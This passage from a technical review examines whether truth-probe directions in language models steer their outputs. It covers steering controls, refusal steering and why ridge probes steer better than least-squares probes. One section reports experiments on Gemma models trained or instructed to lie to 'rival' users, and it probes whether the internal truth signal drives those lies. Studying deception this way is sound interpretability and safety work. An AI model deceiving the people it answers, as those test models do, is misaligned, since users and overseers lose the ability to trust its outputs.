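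Yet the difference-in-means edit from this dataset scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. These scores sum to 1.24, so the edit did more than make the model insensitive to the statement. Marks and Tegmark describe it as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions, which fits the averages but not every comparison. In the 70B model, its false→true score of 0.68 is higher than those of three of the four difference-in-means truth directions, including the one from affirmative city statements (0.58). Its true→false score is only 0.27.

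They tentatively attribute this to the 0.95 correlation on the test set. Moving a translation from "improbable" to "probable" requires almost the same change in the answer as moving it from "false" to "true". A high NIE on these statements is therefore good evidence that a direction can change the answer, but weak evidence that it should be called a "truth" direction.

The correlation doesn't show what the probable-text direction contains. The model may use probability as a cue when it judges a statement. Or an unlikely last word may often make a passage wrong or nonsensical, so the difference in means would include part of the truth direction. The logistic regression edit from the same passages scored only 0.05 and 0.08 in the 13B model. This fits the second possibility, since logistic regression can discard information that isn't needed to tell the passages apart, but it did badly in this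 model with every dataset.

The polarity problem also applies here. Every test statement was affirmative ($p = +1$), so adding either of Bürger and colleagues' two directions, $t_G$ or $t_P$, should turn FALSE into TRUE. The improvement from 0.77 to 0.85 shows that negated training data gave a more effective edit, but not that the edited variable is independent of polarity.

Negated test statements would distinguish between the candidates, just as positions with the other player to move distinguish "mine" from "white". Examples are the false statement that "carne" does not mean "meat" and the true statement that "carne" does not mean "goat".

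| Negated statement | Before the edit | After adding a truth direction | After adding an association direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "carne" does not mean "meat" | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| "carne" does not mean "goat" | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |

The last column assumes that the model combines the association with the word "not" after the edit. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* recommends testing probes on negated datasets for the same reason. Marks and Tegmark's probes often classified negated statements correctly, but their published edits don't include this test. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) has since used interchange edits to study a related variable, whether an assumption and a claim have the same polarity.

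An edit that works on negated statements could still be changing something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, so "true" and "commonly believed" have the same label throughout their curated data. Separating the two would require statements that most people believe but the model represents as false.

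## When truth directions steer a model and when they do not

Marks and Tegmark's edits only had to change whether the model favored the word TRUE or FALSE. Later studies have shifted activations along truth directions and measured other outputs, such as which of two names the model prefers as an answer, what it writes in free-form answers, and whether it lies. The effects are mostly smaller, and a direction that decodes truth almost perfectly can have no effect or make answers slightly worse.

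### General and domain-specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares a direction that decodes truth in many domains with directions that each decode it in only one. The domains include definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. The paper also tests sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

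In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of the first five domains worked on the other four but were close to chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.) A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, although training on a single domain doesn't find it.

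A probe trained on one domain can mix general and domain-specific information. Ying and colleagues separated the two by repeatedly removing directions:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. This gives several general directions, all at right angles to each other.
3. With the general directions removed, train probes on one domain at a time.

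They also removed directions that some but not all domains shared. The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate in every domain. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

For the causal test they used Llama-8B and added each direction, multiplied by −2, to the output of the MLP at layer 15. They asked 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. The score was the change that the edit made to

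$$\text{diff} = \log P(a^+) - \log P(a^-).$$

The average change was +0.05 for 14 domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one.

These effects are small. With natural logarithms, a correct answer that was 10 times as likely as the wrong one becomes about 10.5 times as likely after a domain-specific edit and 9.3 times as likely after the general edit. The edits did almost nothing when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. In the tenth of questions where it was most confident in the right answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their edits adjust confidence and don't reliably flip answers.

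This pattern has an explanation that doesn't involve truth. Suppose an edit multiplies every difference by $1 + \varepsilon$, making the model slightly more or less sure of whatever it already preferred. The score then changes by $\varepsilon \cdot \text{diff}$, which grows with the model's initial confidence. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the average change is positive, because the model initially favoured the right answer in about 90% of cases. An edit that mildly disrupts the activation would probably make $\varepsilon$ negative, so many vectors of the same length might produce something like −0.07. A comparison with random directions would settle this, but Ying and colleagues don't report one. The +0.05 is harder to explain by disruption, which seems unlikely to make a model more confident.

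Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a mixture of domain-specific ones and that only the domain-specific ones affect the output, but mixing alone can't explain the results. Suppose the model uses (1, 0) for facts and (0, 1) for sycophancy, and the general probe finds the mixture (1, 1)/√2. Removing that mixture from the facts direction and rescaling to unit length leaves (1, −1)/√2. Adding one unit of either the mixture or this remainder raises the first entry by 0.71, so the two should steer factual answers equally well.

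The general edit and the facts edit have different effects if raising the second entry harms factual answers, because the general edit raises it and the facts edit lowers it. The direction left over for sycophancy would be (−1, 1)/√2, which lowers the useful entry and raises the harmful one, so it should do the most damage. Ying and colleagues found this order, which fits their other suggestion that the general direction combines factual information with information about sycophancy.

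### Random directions as a control

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did compare their direction with random ones. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a probe on 200 of them to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They then added the probe's direction at every token position of one layer while the model wrote answers to the other 617 questions. They varied the strength from −5 to +5, with each unit equal to 5% of the average length of an activation.

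In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the error rate was 0.56 without an edit, 0.61 at −5 and 0.52 at +5. Cho and colleagues report an effect of 9.1 percentage points, which is the difference between −5 and +5. The best edit lowered the error rate by only about four points compared with the unedited model. The table gives the difference between −5 and +5 for all six models, and positive numbers mean fewer errors at +5.

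| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction beats both controls in every model, which is good evidence that the direction of the edit matters. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.8 points, so only the three largest effects clearly stand out from the noise. The runs use the same questions, so the real error is probably smaller. In Gemma, the orthogonal direction changed the error rate more than the learned one did.

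The orthogonal control also adds little to the random one. Cho and colleagues made it by taking a random vector and removing its component along the learned direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has almost no such component, so the two controls test nearly the same thing. Testing twenty random directions per model and reporting the spread of their effects would better show what an arbitrary push of this size does.

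The grading method is a bigger concern. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the reference correct answers than with the incorrect ones, so an edit that changed the model's phrasing could improve the score without making the answers truer. When Cho and colleagues graded 300 unedited answers both this way and with a language model as judge, the two methods agreed poorly.

The same paper presents two other interventions as causal evidence, but Cho and colleagues did not score the model's answers in either one. In the first, removing the correctness direction reduced a probe's accuracy to chance. In the second, they ran distributed alignment search on stored activations to find how many dimensions they had to swap between correct and incorrect examples to flip a classifier's prediction. They needed at most five. Both results describe how correctness can be decoded, but they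 don't show whether the rest of the network uses it.

### Random words as a control

A different control keeps the direction fixed and varies the word whose probability is measured. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and stopped the model just before the last word. They moved the activation at that point along a truth direction, once forwards and once backwards. Each time they recorded how much the log-probability changed for the correct ending (c) and for a random ending of the same length (r). The effect specific to the correct ending is

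$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_c^{+} - \Delta_r^{+}) - (\Delta_c^{-} - \Delta_r^{-}).$$

Suppose the forward push changes the log-probability of "Latvia" by +0.3 and of the random ending by +0.1, and the backward push changes them by −0.2 and −0.1. Relative to the random ending, "Latvia" gains 0.2 under the forward push and loses 0.1 under the backward push, so $\beta_3 = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. An edit that only damages the activation should make "Latvia" less likely by about the same amount in either direction, so the two terms cancel.

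They divided the absolute value of $\beta_3$ by the residual standard deviation and pooled the result over all their models and datasets. They call this the normalized interaction effect (NIE), which is unrelated to the NIE in the LLaMA-2 experiments. At the strongest dose, the direction from their own probe, which looks for the truth signal in every token of a statement, scored 0.439, compared with 0.411 for the probe by Bürger and colleagues and 0.155 for the difference in means.

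The absolute value makes these scores hard to interpret. A direction that made correct endings less likely when pushed towards "true" would score as well as one that made them more likely. Even a random direction would score above zero, because it would favour one of the two endings at least slightly. The ranking of the probes is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one score.

Random words and random directions also rule out different things. A random ending can show that an edit doesn't raise every word equally, but an edit that favoured plausible countries in general would still pass this test. Ying and colleagues' wrong answers are a stricter comparison in this respect because they are the same type of answer as the right ones.

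The difference in means came last, which is odd because it clearly beat logistic regression at turning FALSE into TRUE in the 13B LLaMA-2 model. One possible reason is where the edit was made. The probe was trained on activations at the end of complete statements. After "The city of Riga is in", there is not yet a complete statement that could be true or false, so the same direction may represent something else or nothing at that point.

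### Near-complete switching between two answers

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found the largest effects in *How Context Shapes Truth*, which mainly studies how a truth direction changes when the prompt includes a relevant passage. Their prompts presented a statement and told the model which answer to give, "Yes" or "No", so that each statement had both a true and a false completion. They then added a difference-in-means direction and counted how many completions switched between true and false.

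On nearly every dataset, at least 98% of completions switched in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and SmolLM3-3B, with or without the passage. The exception was one dataset on which 71% of Llama's completions switched without the passage. In Qwen3-4B, the share that switched ranged from 11% to 100%.

These results are best cases, because Adarsh and colleagues report the layer and strength that switched the most completions. They give no figures for random directions. Damage to the model couldn't produce these results alone, since a model reduced to guessing between two answers would switch only about half the time. A more serious alternative explanation is that the direction might favour the word "Yes". Such a direction would have the same effect as a truth direction on true statements but the opposite effect on false ones, so separate results for true and false statements would help distinguish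 the two explanations.

Qwen's low scores are weak evidence that its truth direction has no effect. In most cases its best steering strength was 50, the largest value in the results, so stronger steering might have had a larger effect.

### A null result with a floor

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested truth directions on models that lie. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user who asks for it is either an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. One version of Gemma-2-9B learned this from rewards and lied to rivals every time. Another was instructed to deceive rivals but told them the truth about 21% of the time. In the reward-trained version, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation decoded the bit perfectly on new rival trials.

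Jayabahu first added the probe's direction at strengths up to about 9% of a typical activation's length, and neither model's behaviour changed noticeably. In the instructed model, the share of truthful answers to rivals stayed between 0.214 and 0.226 while the strength increased eightfold.

A floor effect could have hidden part of the result. The instructed model never told a rival the truth when the bit was 0, so that rate could not fall. It told the truth 42% of the time when the bit was 1, so only those trials could show a decrease, and averaging the two groups halves any decrease. The decisive test was therefore to steer much harder, both backwards and forwards, and look at the trials with a bit of 1 separately.

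| Strength, relative to a typical activation | Truthful when the bit is 1 | Truthful when the bit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1.37 | 0.365 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.419 | 0.000 |
| +0.69 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| +1.37 | 0.431 | 0.000 |

The direction influences the instructed model's answers, and steering the opposite way reverses the effect. The fall at the highest strength probably comes from general damage to the model. The original test found no effect in this model because its edits were too weak and its score was too coarse.

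However, the effect has the opposite sign from what we would expect if the model lied by inverting the edited bit. A positive push moves the activation towards "the bit is 1", so the model should have answered 0 more often, and been truthful less often when the bit was 1. Instead it became more truthful. At an earlier layer, strong pushes in one direction made the model always answer 1, and strong pushes in the other made it always answer 0. The answer follows the pushed value, which suggests that the edit acts on the answer rather than on the fact the model is lying about. Jayabahu is more cautious, and says only that a uniform push can't distinguish a truth bit that the model uses from a bias towards one answer.

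In the reward-trained model, steering along the direction still did almost nothing at strengths of up to 1.35 times a typical activation. At most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. The model's rate of truthful answers was already at the floor, but that doesn't explain the null result, because steering could still have raised the rate. If the lie depended on the bit along this direction, pushing towards the *wrong* bit should have produced truthful answers, and a uniform push is towards the wrong bit on about half the trials. Replacing the whole activation did flip the answers, so the later layers could still respond to a change at that point. I think this null result is informative about this direction at the tested layers, but not about every way the model might use the bit.

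Jayabahu also tried a version that always pushed towards the true bit. If a model lies by giving the opposite of that bit, this push would only reinforce the lie, so we can learn little from the lack of any effect there.

Removing the direction also changed nothing, but this null result is uninformative for a different reason, which is that a new probe could still decode the bit perfectly from what was left. Even after Jayabahu removed up to eight directions, new probes decoded the bit better than chance, so the model could still have been using it.

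### Relabelling, choosing and recalling

What a direction has to accomplish depends on which output a study measures. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows this within a single model, Qwen3-1.7B, which either refuses or makes something up when it can't answer a factual question. Kazei trained one probe to separate refusals from wrong answers and another to separate correct answers from the rest, then shifted the model's activations along each probe's direction once, at the last token of the prompt.

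On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, a push along the refusal direction about 0.9 times as long as the activation raised the share of replies that began like a refusal, typically with "As", from 10% to 97%. Only 30% of the replies became actual refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. Random directions of similar length produced at most 40% refusal-like openings and 13% actual refusals. Forcing the reply to start with "As", without any edit, produced refusals 37% of the time, so the direction seems to do little beyond choosing the first word. A strong push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers. In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no longer than the activation turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions.

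The correctness direction did not steer the model toward correct answers. At the largest strength, 17% of wrong answers became correct, but the figure was the same whether the push was toward correctness or away from it. Most of these changes came from five questions, and in the cases Kazei inspected, the right answer had already been nearly the model's top choice.

There is a simple reason to expect this difference. The edit adds the same vector $d$ whatever the question is. Suppose for a moment that the rest of the network is linear, and let $u_a$ describe how strongly the score of answer $a$ responds to the activation. The edit then changes the log-odds between two answers by

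$$\alpha\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot d.$$

If actor $a$ won an Oscar in 1968 and actor $b$ won in another year, then $a$ is the right answer when the question is about 1968 and $b$ is right when it is about the other year. An edit that favours $a$ over $b$ by the same amount on both questions helps on the first and hurts equally on the second. A fixed vector can favour right answers in general only by interacting with something specific to each question, such as a fact that the model has already partly retrieved, so the edit has nothing to amplify if the model never learned the fact.

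This also makes Ying and colleagues' +0.05 a little more impressive. Their wrong answers were the right answers to other questions, so any direct effect on particular names should roughly cancel out across the whole set.

Relabelling a statement is much easier, because the same two words work for every statement. Refusing is even easier, because the same opening works for any question.

| What the edit has to do | Do the same words work for every input? | Result |
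| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch between "Yes" and "No" (Adarsh and colleagues) | yes | at least 98% switch in most cases, in three of four models |
| Start a refusal (Kazei) | yes | rises from 10% to 97% |
| Favour the right answer over a wrong one (Ying and colleagues) | no | +0.05 for domain-specific directions, −0.07 for the general one |
| Answer misconception questions correctly (Cho and colleagues) | no | errors fall from 0.56 to 0.52 in Qwen2-7B |
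| Correct a wrong answer (Kazei) | no | 17%, whichever way the push goes |

The studies also differ in model, layer and steering strength, so we can't conclude from the table that the output measure causes the gap. Kazei's two experiments come closest to a fair comparison, but they used different layers.

Kazei's null result for correctness is also weaker than it first appears. The probe predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than a classifier given only features of the question, a difference within the noise. The probe may not have found a correctness direction in this model, in which case the edit tested very little. With 30 questions per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Still, the symmetry between the two pushes rules out a large effect in the intended direction.

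Llama 3.2 3B would be a better model for this test. Kazei's correctness probes beat the question features by 21 to 25 points in that model on two other sets of factual questions, and it is one of the models in which Cho and colleagues' edit reduced errors. If pushing along the probe's direction still failed to correct wrong answers, a poor probe would no longer be a likely explanation.

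## How the fitting of a probe decides whether its direction steers

Kazei's edit may have failed because the correctness probe had found very little. But even a probe that predicts its variable almost perfectly can give a direction that has no effect when used to steer. Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear probe to a numerical variable, which chooses the weights that minimize the squared error on the training examples. Adding a penalty on large weights made the probes decode less accurately but steer far better.

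### Two variables with known effects

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained the first of the two networks in the study, a four-layer transformer with 64 entries per activation. It predicts letters emitted by a hidden process with three states. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own letter (A, B or C) with probability 0.85.

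An observer who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state. The best they can do is hold a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and update it after every letter. If $\eta$ is the belief and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities for moving between states while emitting the letter $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the three probabilities sum to 1. Shai and colleagues recovered this belief from the network's activations by linear regression, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. They didn't edit along the directions they found.

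The belief determines the right prediction exactly. An observer who is certain of the first state should give A a probability of about 0.77, and one who is certain of the second should give it 0.11. Halfway between the two beliefs, the right probability is 0.44. We can therefore ask whether an edit moves the output by the right amount as well as in the right direction. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues measure this by the intervention loss,

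$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{y} - g(f + \delta f) \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the variable's original value, $\delta f$ is the change the edit should make, $g$ gives the right output for any value, and $\tilde{y}$ is the output after the edit.

The second network is Llama-2-7B, and the variable is a person's year of birth. The prompt gives a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next token is the digit for the decade. The output is the expected decade, the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. The researchers make an interchange edit at the last token of the name in layer 8, with another person's prompt as the second input. If the direction works, the expected decade should move to the other person's.

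The researchers chose birth years because earlier edits had already changed a model's answers about them. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) used partial least squares, which looks for directions with a high covariance with the target. In Llama-2-13B, edits along one of these directions changed the answer for the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, to years ranging from 1880 to 2012. So if another direction fails on the same kind of question, the reason is unlikely to be that there is no usable encoding.

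### Learning a direction from edits

To judge the probes, Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues needed a direction that does steer. They got one from distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced. For a single direction it works like this:

1. Take a base input and a source input, and work out what the output should be if the base input had the source's value of the variable.
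2. Make an interchange edit along a unit vector $v$, from the source activation $h_s$ to the base activation $h_b$.
3. Run the rest of the network and measure how far the output is from the right one.
4. Change $v$ by gradient descent to reduce this error, with the network's weights fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

For birth years, with $\hat{y}$ as the expected decade and $y_s$ as the source person's decade, DAS minimizes

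$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{y}\big(h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v\big) - y_s\big]^2.$$

A variable may need more than one direction. The belief needs two, because its three probabilities sum to 1. For such variables, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps several of the rotated coordinates. In the original method, the experimenter chooses the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns that number.

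The search can find encodings that simpler searches miss. On Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of objects, swaps along the learned directions gave the right output in up to 100% of cases, compared with at most 60% when searching through groups of individual neurons.

A DAS direction steers well almost by definition, because DAS optimizes for steering. DAS can partly succeed even where there is nothing to find. Geiger and colleagues found that it could raise the share of correct outputs above chance in an untrained network whose hidden layer was far larger than its input. A DAS direction is useful here as a reference for how much a single edit can achieve. A probe that arrives at nearly the same direction without access to the outputs is more informative.

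### Why regression puts large weights on quiet directions

Let $a_j$ be the activation on example $j$ and $f_j$ the target, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights:

$$\sum_j (w \cdot a_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares. The problem becomes simple if we describe the activations by their principal components, which are directions at right angles along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The cross terms between directions then vanish, so we can solve for each weight separately. If $z_j$ is the coordinate along one of these directions and $w$ is now the weight on it, the part of the loss that depends on $w$ is

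$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j z_j (w z_j - f_j) + \lambda w = 0$. Dividing by the number of examples $n$ and solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma_z^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance along the direction.

The trouble comes from quiet directions, along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose one of them has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance with the target still won't be exactly zero, and chance alone typically makes it about $\sigma_z \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's spread (its standard deviation). Without a penalty, we divide this by $\sigma_z^2$ and get a typical weight of

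$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z \sqrt{n}},$$

which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter.

The table compares a quiet direction with one that the network uses, given 10,000 examples and a target with a spread of 1. I set the covariance between the used direction and the target to 0.5.

| Direction | Spread | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, $\lambda/n = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
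| Used by the network | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Quiet and unrelated | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

The quiet direction hardly affects the predictions, because its coordinate is typically about 0.001 and even a weight of 10 adds only 0.01 to a prediction. But the direction of the weight vector depends only on the weights, and the unpenalized vector points 87° away from the direction the network uses. An interchange edit along this vector changes the used coordinate by about 0.25% of the right amount. Adding the vector until the probe's output rises by 1 mostly moves the quiet coordinate, by about 100 times its normal spread. The penalty reduces the angle to about 0.1°.

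More data helps only slowly, because the weight shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing it from 10 to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

With a very large $\lambda$, the ridge probe's weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, so a direction that varies a lot but is unrelated to the target still gets a small weight. In Llama, the ridge probe that steered best gave little weight to the top principal component, along which the variance was 25,570. The variance along the probe's own direction was 3.83.

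### How the three directions compare

Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and kept the probe whose edits had the lowest intervention loss. The decoding errors below are for the examples used in fitting. For DAS, which isn't a probe, the decoding error comes from a linear readout of its directions.

| Network and direction | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
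| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe decodes best, but its edits do almost nothing. On Llama, they give a loss of 13.7, the same as with no edit. DAS shows the opposite pattern on Llama. It steers best, but its decoding error is 0.69. Because birth years were scaled to a variance of 1, this error means that the DAS direction accounts for only 31% of the variation in birth year.

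The angles are unlikely to be due to chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is almost always within a few degrees of 90°, so choosing the best of a dozen ridge probes couldn't produce an angle of 26° unless at least one of them already pointed that way.

The Llama edits are only partly successful, though. A loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without an edit. Moving every answer about 30% of the way to the right decade would produce this improvement. An edit that made the model give the average decade for everyone could also produce it, because half of the original loss probably comes from the spread of the base people's decades. I think partial movement is more likely, since the edit copies naturally occurring values along a single direction and Heinzerling and Inui's edits produced graded changes. On the small transformer,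 the ridge edit reduces the loss about a hundredfold, which a constant answer couldn't do.

The least-squares probe's weights also lie where the derivation predicts. On Llama, the researchers used half of the prompts to find the principal components and the other half to measure each component's covariance with birth year. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero and 120 were not. Chance alone would put only about 11 outside that range, so around 100 components probably have a real relation to birth year, and nearly all the rest look like noise.

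To check whether components that are inert individually could steer in combination, the researchers used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. These components held about 35% of the probe's squared weight. The search found no direction that changed the output.

### Held-out accuracy can miss the fault

Testing a probe on new examples is the usual protection against fitting noise, and it works on Llama. When Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge error hardly changed (0.27 and 0.28).

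Ordinary overfitting explains the size of this jump. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples, standard theory predicts a held-out error about $1/(1 - 4096/6400)^2 \approx 7.7$ times the training error, and the observed ratio is 7.6. The same theory predicts an error of about 0.14 for the best possible linear probe, half the ridge probe's error. The penalty that gives the best steering therefore seems to discard some real information about birth years along with the noise.

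On the small transformer, choosing a probe by held-out accuracy would select the wrong one for steering. The least-squares probe had a held-out error of 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe, but edits along its direction had no effect. In the main experiment, the researchers fitted the probes on every possible sequence of one to eight letters, leaving none to hold out, so sampling noise can't explain the inert direction there.

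The formula for the weights still applies, since it inflates any small covariance along a quiet direction, whatever its source. One direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues leave the source of its covariance open. Its standard deviation of about one billionth could be rounding error, but the probe's good held-out accuracy suggests that some of the other quiet directions contain real information about the belief, which the network doesn't use.

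### How far the result extends

The derivation covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes for yes/no variables use logistic regression. The experiments test only one language model and one variable in it. The Llama probe also had about twice as many examples as dimensions. Unpenalized regression is especially noisy in that range, so a probe fitted on far more data might do better.

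The penalty is hard to choose in practice. As it grows, the intervention loss on both networks falls and then rises, while the decoding error only rises. The researchers chose the penalty by how well the edits worked, which requires knowing what the output should be. Someone who has only labels can't do this, and choosing by held-out accuracy instead can lead back to the inert probe, as the small transformer shows. A large variance along the direction isn't a reliable guide either, because the variance keeps growing with the penalty after the edits have started to get worse.

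The theory explains why least squares is unreliable, but it doesn't guarantee that a penalized probe will find the direction the network uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that singling out one of many equally accurate probes requires further constraints, such as sparsity or independence. A penalty on the weights is one such constraint, and it happens to work well on these two networks.

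*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) steers the properties of generated molecules along regression weights. It uses ordinary regression because a ridge penalty may shrink or rotate the fitted vector. The penalty does rotate the vector, but on Llama and the small transformer that rotation made the edits work. Omitting the penalty should do less harm where no direction has very low variance.

### Reading and steering favour different directions

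A probe can point away from the best steering direction even without any noise in quiet directions. Logistic regression tilted away from the difference in means on LLaMA-2's truth data because the tilt cancels other features. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the whole range between a probe that makes this correction fully and one that doesn't make it at all. With $\Delta\mu$ for the difference in means and $\Sigma_W$ for the covariance within each class, their directions are

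$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for the covariance, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the direction of $\Delta\mu$. Ridge regression on yes/no labels produces the same family of directions, because the covariance of the activations with such a label is proportional to $\Delta\mu$, and using the total covariance instead of $\Sigma_W$ changes only the length of the result. The experiment therefore extends the comparison of penalties to yes/no variables.

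Sadeghi and Becker tested two variables, truthfulness and sentiment, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered along each direction just hard enough to change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by a fixed amount, so that no direction could score better merely by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness, they measured how far an edit raised the true answer above the best false one.

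In all six combinations of model and variable, probes decoded best when $\lambda$ was about one to three times the average variance per dimension. They steered best when it was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which put their directions much closer to the difference in means. The probes that decoded best had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means, but on truthfulness they steered only 21–64% as well. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the direction that steered best was either the same as the best decoder's or closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 cases.

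The probe's direction steers about as well as the difference in means in some cases and worse in others. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two did 27–56% better than the difference in means. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers matched the texts used for probing and steering. In a third test, they steered models towards "unknown" to make them decline questions they couldn't answer. The probe's direction worked about as well as the difference in means in Qwen and Gemma, but less well in Llama.

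*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) drew a similar distinction for brain recordings. A decoder can give a large weight to a channel that contains no signal, because the channel helps to cancel noise in others. Multiplying a decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the data turns them into a pattern that shows how the data vary with the signal. For a least-squares probe this gives

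$$\Sigma w = \Sigma\, \Sigma^{-1} \mathrm{cov}(a, f) = \mathrm{cov}(a, f),$$

which is also the direction that ridge regression approaches as the penalty grows. An experimenter with an inert least-squares probe can therefore get a more promising direction without refitting it, although on Llama a moderate penalty steered better than a very large one.

The difference in means can also fail to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that this happens when the direction separating the classes is poorly aligned with the model's final map to token scores, even if a nonlinear probe can decode the concept.

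### Large weights on inactive features

A weight can also mislead when we describe the activation by learned features instead of principal components. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing their truth probe's entire direction changed 18% of Gemma's answers. Deleting the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed only about 6%. They then selected 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on both the feature's alignment with the probe and how active it is. Deleting these changed 17.6% of answers.

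The well-aligned features resemble the quiet direction with a weight of 10. They look important from the weights, but some are rarely or only weakly active. Deleting the 16 best-aligned features changed fewer answers than deleting 16 features that also ranked highly for their effect on the output, even though it removed 13.9% of the activation's length, more than twice as much. The size of the deletion therefore doesn't explain the difference.

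Tiwari and colleagues also tried a logistic regression probe but left it out of their main analysis because its weights depended heavily on the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty setting, but its largest weights moved to different features. Of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe, about 23 remained in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and 4 under the strongest. They didn't test which of these probes steers best, so the ridge experiment has yet to be repeated with logistic regression.

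### When a failed edit condemns the probe

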